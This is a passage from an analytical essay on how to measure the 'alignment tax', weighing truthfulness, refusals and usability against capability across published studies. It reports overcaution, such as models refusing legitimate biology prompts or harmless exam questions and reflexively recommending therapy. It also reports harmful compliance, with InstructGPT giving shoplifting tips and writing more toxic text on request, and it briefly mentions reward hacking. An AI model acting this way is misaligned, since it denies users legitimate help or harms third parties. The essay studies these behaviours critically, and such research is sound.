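| Before honesty training | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 73.7 | 5.56 |
| Confidence-Verb | 58.9 | 10.7 | 74.1 | 73.3 | 5.54 |
| Multisample | 67.7 | 15.9 | 75.9 | 68.9 | 5.52 |

In their section on the alignment tax, Yang and colleagues measure the tax as a loss of helpfulness. An automatic judge, whose ratings appear in the table, and GPT-4 each rated the models on requests such as summaries and creative writing. The loss was at most 0.06 points out of 10, and they conclude that honesty reduces helpfulness very little. However, Multisample lost 4.8 points of accuracy on trivia, more than PPO-ptx lost on its zero-shot language tests. The helpfulness requests rarely call for "I don't know", so they are unlikely to reveal a loss on factual questions.

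Helpfulness, like honesty, is one of Askell and colleagues' three criteria for alignment. If the effect of honesty is measured as lost helpfulness, the comparison is between two parts of alignment, and nothing in it counts as capability unless accuracy does.

Whether the lost accuracy makes the model worse overall depends on what people ask. On 1,000 questions about scientific papers too recent for the model to know, one version of the training, which taught the model to state its confidence as a number, raised the rate at which it admitted ignorance from 0% to 87.3%. On 1,000 questions the model could certainly answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 96%. If a wrong answer lowers the score as much as a right one raises it, the training gives a net gain once about 4% of the questions are unanswerable. Real questions include many of middling difficulty, where the balance would be less favourable.

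As a comparison, the researchers also trained the same model on the correct answers to all 8,000 questions, roughly a quarter of which it could hardly have known. Its accuracy on the questions it could certainly answer before fell from 100% to 87.7%. They suspect that the training taught the model to answer beyond its knowledge. This attempt to add facts made the model less truthful, so not every such attempt should count as a capability gain.

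### Truthfulness as a trained trait

OpenAI's researchers still count truthfulness as alignment, as they did for InstructGPT. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) train a model on fifteen beneficial traits, including truthfulness. They test truthfulness in invented conversations, each with its own marking criteria.

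In one example, a user is writing a blog post about curcumin, a compound in turmeric, as a treatment for Crohn's disease. The assistant earlier cited a clinical trial that the user cannot find. A good answer clearly withdraws the claim, invents no new references, and distinguishes the evidence on Crohn's disease from the evidence on ulcerative colitis, a related illness. The first two criteria are about honesty and the third requires medical knowledge, so even a test designed for a trait measures both honesty and knowledge.

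The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with such conversations and compared it with a model that had the same amount of computing but only the usual data. They count the following as capability:

| Test | Usual training | With trait training |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 76.2% |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2% | 71.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4% | 30.5% |

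They report instruction following alongside these, with a score that rose from 16.4% to 17.6%. They count tests of deception, factual errors and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) as alignment, along with MASK, on which the trained model also did better. They count HealthBench, which is scored on doctors' criteria, as public benefit, although the gains on their health tests were especially large on measures of factual accuracy.

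With truthfulness counted only as alignment, scores on the three capability tests still rose by 5.5 points on average. The gains in mathematics and instruction following could be chance, but those in science and software engineering are much larger than chance would explain. Counting truthfulness as capability would make this model's alignment bonus larger and could not change its sign, whereas it could in the InstructGPT calculation. Jagadeesh and colleagues claim only that the alignment gains need not sacrifice capability, and they compare their model with one that had already had ordinary training.

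Two of their controls help separate knowledge from tendency. A model whose trait conversations were all about health became less deceptive in its reasoning on tests outside health, and its score for avoiding deception rose from 59.5% to 66.3%. Conversations about health teach little that would help on those tests, so a change in tendency is the better explanation. In the other control, the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead. The improvement disappeared, so the conversations alone did not produce it.

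Refusals explain some of the gain but not most of it. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. In cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

### Which column

One argument for counting truthfulness as capability starts with trivia. Bai and colleagues included a trivia test in their capability average, and Sun and colleagues included factual question-answering in theirs. TruthfulQA also consists of factual questions with right and wrong answers, so it seems arbitrary to classify a question about fortune cookies differently because its wrong answer is popular. Whether the model didn't know the answer or was imitating a common misconception, the person who asked is equally misinformed, and a correction is worth the same to them.

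The control questions can be used to argue that gains in truthfulness count as alignment. The same model failed on fortune cookies but succeeded on chocolate chip cookies, so its failures had a cause that ordinary trivia does not test. But later and larger models improved on TruthfulQA without special treatment, which suggests that the cause was not so different from what ordinary trivia tests.

The better argument for counting honesty as alignment is that developers don't get it simply by building a more capable model. The alignment tax is meant to measure what it takes to get good behaviour that would not have come with greater capability anyway. Accuracy improves with scale, but honesty under pressure does not, and on MASK it declined as models scaled. If a developer has to work for honesty, then honesty is the result of that work, and it makes no sense to subtract it from the tax as a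 capability gain.

This argument is convincing for honesty, but it does not apply to all of a TruthfulQA gain. TruthfulQA puts no pressure on the model, and a model can fail there because it believes a myth. By MASK's definitions, that model is honest but inaccurate. Better answers to neutral questions should therefore count as capability, and a smaller gap between those answers and what the model says under pressure should count as alignment. For abstention, better recognition of which answers are unreliable is capability, greater willingness to decline is alignment, and correct answers lost through needless caution are part of the alignment tax.

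InstructGPT's 43.8-point gain still has to be classed as capability or alignment. Training on the contractors' demonstrations alone raised the share of true and informative answers from GPT-3's 25.1% to only 27.1%, while plain PPO, which went on to learn from the reward model, reached 75.2%. Demonstrations can contain facts, but a reward is a single number for each answer and can only make more likely what the model already writes some of the time. Most of the gain therefore probably came from answers GPT-3 could already produce. It could still count as capability on the reliability definition, under which a model that gives the right answer once in twenty attempts lacks the capability, and training that raises this to nineteen in twenty supplies it. Harding and Sharadin would ask whether the nineteen wrong answers before training were attempts at the truth. For a model trained only to continue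 human writing, a popular myth is a successful continuation, which favours classing the gain as alignment.

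## Harmlessness: lost ability or declined use

Unlike a truthful answer, which usually helps the person who asked, a refusal mostly helps other people. When an assistant declines to help plan a bank robbery, the user loses a service and the bank's staff are safer, but the assistant may still be just as able to plan one. To classify the refusal as lost ability or declined use, a researcher has to know what the model could do if it tried, what its user can get from it, and how the refusal affects other people.

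| Event | Ability in the model | What the user gets | Effect on third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses to help plan a robbery | Remains | Nothing | They are safer |
| The model refuses to explain how to kill a frozen program | Remains | Nothing | None |
| Safety training makes the model worse at algebra | Shrinks | Worse answers | None from the loss itself |
| A company's coding assistant declines every other topic | Remains | Code only, as the company wished | Usually none |

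If capability means what a model would achieve if it tried, only the decline in algebra is a loss of capability. Refusing to answer the question about the frozen program denies the user legitimate help and protects nobody, so it belongs in the alignment tax as lost usefulness. Refusing to help the robber is an intended result of alignment, so it should not count as a loss of performance.

### Two goals that pull apart

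Discussions of the conflict between helping and avoiding harm usually cite a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who collected separate data for each goal. For helpfulness, paid workers asked a model for help with ordinary text tasks and picked the more helpful of two answers. For harmlessness, the workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, so the other one was treated as preferable. The researchers then trained preference models (their term for reward models) on mixtures ranging from pure helpfulness data to pure harmlessness data, each containing 42,000 comparisons.

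Preference models trained on only one kind of data agreed with the workers far less than half the time on the other kind. Guessing would have produced about 50% agreement, so these models had learned something that led them to the wrong answer. For example, a model that has only seen people reward thorough help will rate a thorough robbery plan above a polite refusal.

Preference models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data learned to judge both, and larger models did this better. When the researchers raised the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones. Telling them apart is a skill, so a more capable model can be harmless while losing less helpfulness.

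The assistants showed the same conflict. Those trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harm than those trained for both goals. In early versions of the combined training, many assistants were too cautious and recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute part of this conflict to how they collected their data. A flat "I can't answer that" gets a very good harmlessness score and is easy to learn. Because workers always picked the more harmful answer, the data contained no examples of an excellent reply to a dangerous request. The researchers wanted the assistant to act more like a hostage negotiator, explaining why the request is harmful and trying to talk the person out of it. They reduced the conflict by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

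Later work found that the size of the conflict between helpfulness and safety depends heavily on the model. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) further trained two finished assistants on a public dataset in which people had rated answers separately for helpfulness and safety. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a reward model. Training on the helpfulness ratings alone raised the share of harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 7.5% to 57.3% for Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but only from 13.8% to 14.7% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The Qwen result is only weak evidence that the two goals are compatible. Training on the safety ratings didn't make Qwen safer on HarmBench either, so the method seems to have had little effect on that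 model.

The Llama result also suggests that the model still had the ability when it refused. As with InstructGPT's truthful answers, training on comparisons probably got the model to write what it already could.

### When obedience makes a model more harmful

Ouyang and colleagues did not train InstructGPT to refuse requests for harmful text, partly because the harm depends on the context. A developer may want toxic text as training data, for instance. The tax calculated earlier for InstructGPT therefore reflects training for helpfulness and truthfulness, but not for refusals.

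The researchers had the models continue 5,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text that tends to elicit offensive continuations. An automatic service scored the results for toxicity. They ran the test with no instruction, with an instruction to be respectful, and with an instruction to be biased. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, and lower scores mean less toxic text.

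| Instruction | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Be biased | 0.285 | 0.427 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, training made almost no difference to toxicity, but with one, the trained models did more of whatever the user had asked for. The toxicity gap between the respectful and biased conditions is 0.052 for GPT-3 and 0.222 for PPO, so PPO's toxicity responds about four times as strongly to instructions. Ouyang and colleagues call the tendency to follow even harmful instructions perhaps the greatest limitation of their models. For example, when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gave tips. GPT-3's reply was less harmful only because it was useless, consisting of further questions of the same sort, such as how to get out of paying for a car.

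These results reflect a single improvement, in following instructions, which can help or harm third parties depending on who gives the instructions. Counting that improvement as helpfulness and the lower toxicity under the respectful instruction as a separate gain in harmlessness would count one change twice and omit the higher toxicity under the biased instruction. PPO lowers toxicity by 0.028 for each respectful request and raises it by 0.142 for each biased one. If every user gave one of these two instructions, average toxicity would rise once more than about one request in six was for biased text. Better instruction-following is a gain for the user in either case, but whether it is also a gain in harmlessness depends on what users ask for.

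### Refusing what nobody needed to refuse

Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives a commercial example of a tax on legitimate use. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with conservative safety restrictions, which made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Leike counts this as a performance tax because the product worked less well for those purposes than it could have, even though the restrictions did not reduce its ability to generate images. Its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them. Leike notes that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways.

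For language models, this tax varies widely with the type of request. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that on 100,000 real user prompts in English, Beam, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), refused 2.3%, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. Some of those prompts may have deserved a refusal, so the share of wrongly refused requests is probably lower. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests prompts about biological research. Models refused 20.0% of the prompts written to be plainly legitimate and gave only partial help on another 18.0%. Three models refused more than half of the legitimate prompts. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of them but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, so its refusals did not track the risk. Refusals at these rates might lead a biologist to choose another product, though an average user would hardly notice the tax.

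The number also depends on which part of the product refuses. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three layers: a filter that can stop a request before the model answers, the model's own written refusal, and a filter on the finished answer. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, the input filter blocked Claude Opus 5 on 17.4% of prompts, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Nearly three-quarters of the refusals therefore came from the filter. If Anthropic switched it off, the model could attempt the requests it had blocked without further training. A test of the model alone would miss most of the refusals that customers encounter, while a test of the whole product would attribute the filter's refusals to the model.

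Even the count of refusals can be wrong, as when some evaluators search answers for stock apologies. Over the paper's whole set of prompts, this method found that GPT-5 mini refused 32.8%, while a judge that assessed the full answers found 20.9%, because the model often opens with an apology and then answers anyway. For Opus 5, which words its refusals more conversationally, the phrase search found 7.0% and the judge 11.5%.

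Some wrongful refusals are hard to avoid, because no model can always tell who is asking or why. The rule for declining uncertain answers applies here too. If q is the chance that a request is dangerous, V the value of answering a legitimate one and H the harm from answering a dangerous one, the model should answer only when

q < V / (V + H)

If the harm H is nine times the value V, the model should refuse any request with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous, and up to nine in ten of the requests it refuses near that limit will be innocent. Unlike with uncertain answers, the user receives V while other people usually suffer H, so choosing H means deciding whose interests count. A developer who considered only the user would set H to zero and never refuse.

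Bai and colleagues tested how well a simple filter can estimate this kind of risk by measuring how far the internal activity caused by a new prompt lay from the activity caused by ordinary requests for help. Without having seen any harmful examples, the best version put a harmful prompt further away than an ordinary one about 85% of the time. With ten harmful examples, it was right about 94% of the time. A filter that better separates harmful from ordinary prompts lets a developer refuse fewer innocent requests at the same level of protection, so part of the loss to legitimate users shrinks as models improve.

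### Abilities that safety training damages

Safety training can also damage skills unrelated to safety. *Safety Tax* measured this in the reasoning model s1.1-32B, using competition mathematics (AIME), science questions (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). The researchers fine-tuned the model with five passes over 1,000 harmful questions, each paired with a safe response. In one version, every example had the same short reasoning followed by a refusal. In the other, called SafeChain, the examples had long reasoning before the response.

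| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before any reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After direct-refusal training | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain training | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on direct refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. One possible cause is that it learned to think briefly about everything, which would be more a change of habit than a loss of skill. Accuracy scores can't distinguish the two. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites later work in which shorter reasoning in the safety data gave a better trade-off between safety and reasoning, so brevity alone is probably not the explanation.

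Another reasoning model, LIMO-32B, lost 8.1 points on GPQA after SafeChain training and became no safer, with its share of harmful answers rising slightly from 29.5% to 30.5%. A third model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, lost just 1.0 point, but its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The researchers suspect the loss was smaller because SafeChain's text came from a related DeepSeek model and resembled what the trained model already wrote.

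Some of what the study scores as harm is debatable. One question it classes as harmful asks for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word, which a language student might reasonably want. After SafeChain training, s1.1-32B still offered vulgar words but no longer found the right one, so it had lost accuracy without learning to refuse.

Two methods aim to keep safety training from affecting a model's other abilities, and the reported losses from both are small. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small addition that can change the model's processing along only a few directions, eight by default in this study. Training on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe replies cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against Qwen2.5-7B from 40.1% to 7.8%, and the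 model lost less than 2% of its score on tests of conversation, knowledge, mathematics and code. Llama-3.1-8B also lost less than 2%, but Mistral-7B lost 5.3% on conversation and 6.1% on knowledge.

After ordinary fine-tuning of all the parameters on the same prompts, Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 54.5% to 9.3%, while its coding score fell only from 68.6% to 66.3%. Forgetting cannot explain a score of 9.3%, because MMLU questions have four options and a model that had forgotten everything and guessed would still score about 25%. When Mou and colleagues read the answers, they found that such models often refused harmless instructions.

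A simple formula separates the two kinds of loss. If r is the share of questions the model refuses and a is its accuracy on the rest, then

score = (1 − r) × a

If Llama's accuracy on the questions it answered had stayed at 54.5%, it would have had to refuse 83% of the exam to score 9.3%. Its knowledge would be intact, but a researcher who looked only at the score would report a 45-point alignment tax on knowledge. Reporting r and a separately would prevent this mistake with little extra work.

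Niu and colleagues restrict the training mathematically. Let W be a matrix of the model's parameters and K the internal activity that ordinary tasks produce, so that the next stage of the model receives WK. Safety training adds a change Δ. If ΔK = 0, then

(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK

and ordinary tasks produce the same result as before. The researchers estimated K from 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code, and removed from every training step the part that would have altered WK noticeably. This replaces the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model, which protected general ability in their experiments but severely weakened the safety gains.

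The table compares several ways of training Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last column averages the changes on seven tests that Niu and colleagues count as capability: two of knowledge, three of mathematics, one of code and one of following instructions.

| Further training | Harmful answers on HarmBench | Average change in capability, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | – |
| DPO on helpfulness ratings | 57.3% | −5.4 |
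| DPO on safety ratings | 5.7% | −4.7 |
| DPO on half of each | 15.6% | −4.2 |
| BFPO, an earlier method that mixes in general data | 4.2% | +0.6 |
| Niu and colleagues' method | 0.2% | −0.6 |

Training for helpfulness reduced capability more than training for safety did. Most of the 4.7-point loss under the safety ratings therefore seems to come from further training with this method, whatever its goal, rather than from harmlessness. Mou and colleagues found something similar with LoRA, where training on finance or code damaged general performance more than training on refusals did. A researcher who compares a model only before and after safety training will attribute all such damage to alignment.

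The papers' own tables do not match Young's claim that the larger losses under both methods are in mathematics and coding. Niu and colleagues' biggest drop in points is 2.9, on Llama's instruction following, and their mathematics and code scores barely changed. Mistral's losses under LoRA were in conversation and knowledge, and its mathematics score rose. Neither study tested models trained to reason at length, so their small losses do not contradict the large ones in *Safety Tax*. *SAVeR$^2$* is one of several newer methods designed for reasoning models. It first teaches the model to reason about safety, then trains it on examples of moderate difficulty with rewards that a program can check.

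### Is a refusal an incapacity?

In the comments on *The case for a negative alignment tax*, the commenter who objected to the term also counted refusals as a lack of capability, since people often complain about them. The authors thought this was a stretch, because RLHF accounts for most of the difference between a raw text predictor and a usable assistant, and refusing a few requests is a tiny part of that difference.

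The reply concerns RLHF as a whole, which can be a net gain even if its refusals cause some loss. The tax on harmlessness should be measured against a helpful-only model, one trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. Niu and colleagues' results on ordinary tests give little support to the idea that training only for helpfulness preserves more capability, since the model trained only on helpfulness ratings did slightly worse than the one trained on safety ratings. But those tests contain few requests that a cautious model would refuse, so they could hardly show the loss from refusals. That loss is clear on the biology prompts in *RefusalBench*.

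If every refusal counted as an incapacity, a developer could raise a model's capability by undoing its safety training, although the model would gain no knowledge. It makes more sense to count wrongful refusals as lost usefulness, and to count an ability as lost only if neither prompting nor light training can restore it.

Refusing doesn't always lower a product's value, because some customers want refusals. Bai and colleagues mention builders who need a system that answers only a narrow range of requests, such as a coding model that avoids other subjects. A model that reliably declines other requests is worth more to these builders, so declining is a capability if capability means value to the buyer. The end user may disagree, since customers and their users can want different things. Ouyang and colleagues distinguish the two groups and give the example of a customer who wants people to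 spend as long as possible on its platform, which may not be what those people want.

Buyers and third parties also want refusals for different reasons. A coding company that blocks every other topic will turn away a request for a poem but may still accept one for malicious software, because malicious software is code. A buyer's willingness to pay for refusals offsets the cost of harmlessness only where the buyer and third parties want the same refusals, for example when a business pays to keep its chatbot from insulting the public. Otherwise, the developer or its customers bear the cost, and the people protected by the refusals pay nothing.

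## Usability gains and the choice of comparison model

Although refusals withhold help from users, most of what RLHF changed in 2022 made models more useful to them. Ouyang and colleagues illustrate this with a request, written in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. InstructGPT is more usable in the sense that it does useful work in response to an ordinary request. Whether it is also more capable depends on whether GPT-3 could have written the story if given a better request. If so, RLHF only improved elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has.

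### What an hour of prompt-writing recovered

Ouyang and colleagues measured helpfulness mainly by preference. Their contractors compared the models' answers to requests from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data, and preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. That share fell to 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a few-shot prefix, which is text with examples that gets it to follow instructions. To choose the prefix, two of the researchers each spent an hour with GPT-3 and submitted their two best attempts, and the team used the one that earned GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model.

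The Elo scale used in chess makes the two percentages easier to compare. A player with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, and if p is the share of wins, then

lead = 400 × log₁₀ [p / (1 − p)]

InstructGPT leads plain GPT-3 by about 301 Elo points and GPT-3 with the prefix by 156, so the prefix removed about half of the lead. Given the paper's margins of error of 3 and 4 percentage points, the share could be anywhere from a quarter to almost two thirds. The calculation also assumes that preferences between different pairs of models are consistent in the way the Elo scale requires. Even so, two people recovered a large part of RLHF's gain in an hour without training the model, and a longer search would probably have recovered more.

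The requests may have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for earlier versions of it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without the prefix, using requests that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly. Some of the preference for InstructGPT may also have nothing to do with usability, because the researchers told the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the final models.

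OpenAI's announcement of the models suggested that RLHF "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out through prompts alone. It reasoned that the training could teach little that was new, because it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining. The small amount of training is weaker evidence than the prefix, because a little training can sometimes teach a lot. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, describe Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that was trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools with about 0.1% of its pretraining compute. It then beat GPT-3, which is 26 times its size, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. Learning to use a calculator looks more like gaining a new skill than unlocking an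 existing one.

A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so the model could already do whatever it does when prompted. A forum user called Jozdien made this point in reply to rpglover64's question *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model* (2023), which was about how GPT-3 became InstructGPT. Jozdien thought that base GPT-3 could already follow instructions, but that its more general interface hid the ability. Jozdien showed this with a very simple prompt, though after a few lines GPT-3 began to repeat itself and invent new questions.

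GPT-3 therefore had the ability but was unreliable at using it. Another of Ouyang and colleagues' examples asks what a list does in a short program. GPT-3 replied with four multiple-choice options, as if writing an exam, while InstructGPT gave a nearly correct explanation. Over repeated attempts, GPT-3 answered the question about half the time. GPT-3 may already have had this capability if the threshold is success in 40% of attempts, but RLHF may have supplied it if the threshold is 90%.

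### The same model with and without a prompt

Askell and colleagues' long prompt is a cleaner test of elicitation than InstructGPT because it involves no training. It raised the Python scores of their two largest models and lowered those of the smaller ones. Two of the researchers wrote its fourteen conversations ad hoc before building any tests, so they had not tuned it for coding.

If capability means what a model would achieve if it tried, neither change affected capability. The small models kept all their parameters, and removing the prompt would have restored their scores. The researchers presume that the prompt confused the models. Using a 4,600-word prompt takes some skill, so prompting elicits capability best from models that are already capable.

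The small tax on Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, is also hard to interpret. Askell and colleagues found that question formatting changed the scores much more than the prompt did. They suggest that this sensitivity to format might itself be an alignment problem, though their prompt did not reduce it. A researcher could make the tax look larger by choosing a format that suited the unprompted model.

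Askell and colleagues also moved the effect of the prompt into the model itself, since a long prompt takes up space and computing power with every request. In this procedure, called context distillation, they trained a model to predict text as the original would with the prompt in front of it. The training minimises

L(θ) = D[ p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) ]

Here C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p_θ's predictions are from p₀'s. The distilled model did about as well as the prompted one on many of the tests. Contractors preferred the prompted model in conversations about 53% of the time.

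Context distillation changes a model's parameters, but it trains the model to do without a prompt what it could already do with one. A change in parameters therefore does not prove that the model has gained a new capability. If the prompted and distilled models score the same on a test, it would be odd to call the first gain elicitation and the second an increase in ability just because the developer saved one as text and the other as parameters.

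### The case for counting usability

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argues that standard tests miss an important part of performance. He considers the usability taxes "quite significantly negative" for most uses, because base models are hard to manage and "aren't trying to help you". His evidence is that people on average preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt. He thinks most customers would still prefer InstructGPT if OpenAI spent a lot of extra computing power on the base model's answers. He adds that these preferences don't account for content restrictions, which may impose their own tax.

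Leike told Fortune (2022) that reviewers and early customers much preferred InstructGPT although it did slightly worse on some academic tests. Those tests cover only a small part of what customers wanted. In Ouyang and colleagues' data, about 57% of requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18% were for classification or question answering. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic tasks with instructions, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time, so training on academic tasks was a poor substitute for training on what customers asked for.

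Usability also saves money. A few-shot prompt needs no training, but the model has to process the examples with every request. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this made answers 5 to 50 times as expensive in three cases they studied. InstructGPT added nothing to the cost of an answer. A company that compares only scores would therefore underestimate what it gains by replacing a prompted GPT-3 with InstructGPT.

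Leike measures the alignment tax in extra computing. Suppose a base model gives a usable answer half the time, as GPT-3 did with the question about the program. With four attempts, the chance of at least one usable answer is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. An aligned model that succeeds 94% of the time on its first attempt needs one run where the base model needs four, so its alignment tax is −75%, provided that picking out the usable answer takes no extra computing.

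### Usability measured in training compute

Davidson and colleagues offer a way to compare such gains with the gains from building a larger model. They ask how much more computing power the developer would have needed in pretraining to reach the same score, and call the result the compute-equivalent gain. If C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is what a model without the improvement would need to match it, then

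compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

They applied this to what they call post-training enhancements, which include prompts, tools and fine-tuning. They ran no experiments of their own. Many of their figures are lower bounds, which they found by looking for cases where a small model with an enhancement beats a larger model without one.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) gives newer estimates by comparing OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. The paper fits a curve relating training compute to scores and uses it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1.

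| Improvement | Test | Equivalent increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's training | Following instructions | More than 3,900 times |
| InstructGPT's training | Some other language tests | More than 130 times |
| InstructGPT's training | Many other language tests | None |
| Few-shot prompt | SuperGLUE (a set of language tests) | More than 26 times |
| Reasoning training and longer thinking | GPQA (graduate-level science) | About 9 times |

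If these figures count as capability, InstructGPT's alignment bonus is very large. Its training used less than 2% as much compute as GPT-3's, and on following instructions it was worth more than thousands of GPT-3s. Ouyang and colleagues make a milder comparison, concluding that RLHF improved helpfulness more than making the model 100 times larger.

The 3,900 needs careful reading, however. The largest GPT-3 has only about 135 times as many parameters as the smallest InstructGPT, so a direct comparison between the two could not show a gain above 135. Anything higher has to come from combining comparisons or extrapolating. Extrapolation can produce strange results, as another of Davidson and colleagues' calculations shows. They report that 200 times more training compute raised a score in mathematics by 20 points, and that a better way of checking answers raised it by 8. Assuming that scores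 rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the gain from better checking is

200^(8/20) ≈ 8 times the compute

If 200 times more compute had raised the score by only 2 points, the same 8-point improvement would be equivalent to using 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, times the compute. The less a skill benefits from scale, the larger the compute-equivalent gain of anything else that improves it. For one set of improvements in mathematics, the method gave a compute-equivalent gain of 1.2 million, and the researchers warn that some of these estimates look implausibly high.

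InstructGPT's figure is therefore so large partly because a bigger base model is not much better at following instructions. This weakens the case for counting usability as capability. A behaviour that developers cannot easily get by scaling up resembles honesty under pressure, which counts as alignment for the same reason. The resemblance is incomplete, though, because preference test results do correlate with general ability across chat models, and larger InstructGPT models have more skill for the training to bring out.

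Estimates for newer models cover much more than alignment. Epoch AI's central estimate for reasoning models is a gain of about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. It attributes roughly half of the gain to reasoning training and half to longer thinking time, which adds to the cost of every answer. About 10% of its tests showed essentially no improvement. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by 16 to 60 times a year from 2023 to 2025, including the effect of post-training. An earlier study found a fall of about 3 times a year for pretraining alone, but it covered 2012 to 2023, so post-training may not explain the whole difference. Neither Epoch AI's estimate nor MIRI's separates training for good behaviour from training for skill.

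Ouyang and colleagues treat their contractors' preferences as evidence of helpfulness, and so of alignment, while Davidson and colleagues convert InstructGPT's gains in following instructions into training compute, a measure of capability. Both approaches are reasonable, but a developer who used the first figure to show that a model was better aligned and the second to show that aligning it had a negative cost would be counting the same gain twice.

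### Three comparison models, three taxes

How much usability affects the alignment tax depends largely on the comparison model. Suppose a base model scores 60 on a test of everyday requests, or 70 with a few-shot prompt. A helpful-only model scores 75, and a fully aligned model, which also refuses dangerous requests, scores 72.

| Comparison model | Its score | Aligned model's score | Alignment tax |
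|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with a plain prompt | 60 | 72 | −12 |
| Base model with a few-shot prompt | 70 | 72 | −2 |
| Helpful-only model | 75 | 72 | +3 |

The aligned model is identical in every row. Going from the plain base model to the aligned one takes three changes:

−12 = −10 − 5 + 3

The prompt could have added 10 points without training, training for helpfulness added 5 more, and training for harmlessness took away 3. A developer who reports the cost of harmlessness as −12 is crediting harmlessness training with 15 points that the prompt and helpfulness training can account for.

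The choice of comparison model can also change the sign of the measured tax with real data. In Niu and colleagues' experiment, the Llama assistant trained on safety ratings had a tax of 4.7 points compared with the original assistant, but −0.7 points compared with the one trained on helpfulness ratings.

Researchers do not agree on whether a prompted base model counts as the aligned model or the baseline. Askell and colleagues treat it as the aligned model and measure the alignment tax of adding the prompt, while Ouyang and colleagues use GPT-3 with a prefix as a baseline for InstructGPT. In the invented example, Askell and colleagues would record a 10-point bonus for the prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues would subtract the same 10 points from the bonus for RLHF. Both methods are correct as long as their results are not added together.

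*The case for a negative alignment tax* relies on comparing GPT-4 with its base model, GPT-4-base. It states that GPT-4 is far more useful and far more aligned, the opposite of what an alignment tax predicts. One commenter replied that the training combined two changes. Teaching the model to answer questions made it more useful and arguably more dangerous, and teaching it not to give dangerous answers made it slightly less useful and less dangerous. The second change could still carry a positive tax. In the invented example, these changes would be the steps from 60 to 75 and from 75 to 72.

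Another commenter described a positive tax as a case where the base model is hard to get working but, with exactly the right prompt and some luck, sometimes performs better than the aligned model ever does. This tax would not show up with a plain prompt but could with a careful one. The measured tax therefore depends on how much effort goes into prompting the base model. If another day's work on the prompt raised the base model from 70 to 73, the tax in the second row would change from −2 to +1. Anyone who reports a small bonus over a prompted model should say how much effort went into the prompt, as Ouyang and colleagues do.

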